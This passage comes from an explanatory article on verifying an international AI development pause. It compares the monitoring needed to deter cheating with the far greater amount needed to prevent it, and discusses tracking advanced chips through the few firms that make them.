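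The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If chips accumulate while AI capabilities stand still, a cheater can advance faster late in the pause than at the start. Better methods would probably shorten the agreement further, because a secret project would need fewer chips and inspectors would have to spend more to find each project. Limiting new chips would make the agreement last longer.

### Deterrence and prevention

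A country that calculates as Gan assumes will not cheat if the chance of detection is 32 per cent. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. At the start of the pause, this level of monitoring would take 31 months on average to expose cheating that needs only 12 months to succeed.

Likewise, a 40 per cent chance of detection removes the hypothetical developer's profit from concealed skimping, but if it skimped anyway, it would escape the penalty 60 per cent of the time. Some developers might take that risk because they underestimated the chance of detection or cared more about coming first than about money.

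Preventing a breach requires much more monitoring than deterring one. Reducing the cheat's chance of success to 5 per cent at the start of the pause would require an m of ln(20) / 12, or about 0.25. This is nearly eight times the level that deters cheating, and it would cost each country 6.7, although the agreement is worth only 1.5 to each. Even if each country spent the full 1.5 on monitoring, a determined cheat would still have a 51 per cent chance of success.

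Deterrence may be enough for ordinary skimping, but not for an irreversible act. To prevent one, a government needs ways to physically stop a project, and these depend mainly on controlling chips before anyone misuses them.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about tracking chips than about finding hidden buildings. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and only ASML makes the lithography machines used to print them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused to cooperate. If monitoring inside a data centre left serious doubts, the inspectors could cut off its power.

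Their assessment covers only technical feasibility, not commercial resistance or disputes over sovereignty. It also excludes consumer graphics chips, which may become more useful to covert projects as methods improve. Tracking new chips does not locate those already sold, so the longer governments wait to begin, the more hardware they will have to find by other means.
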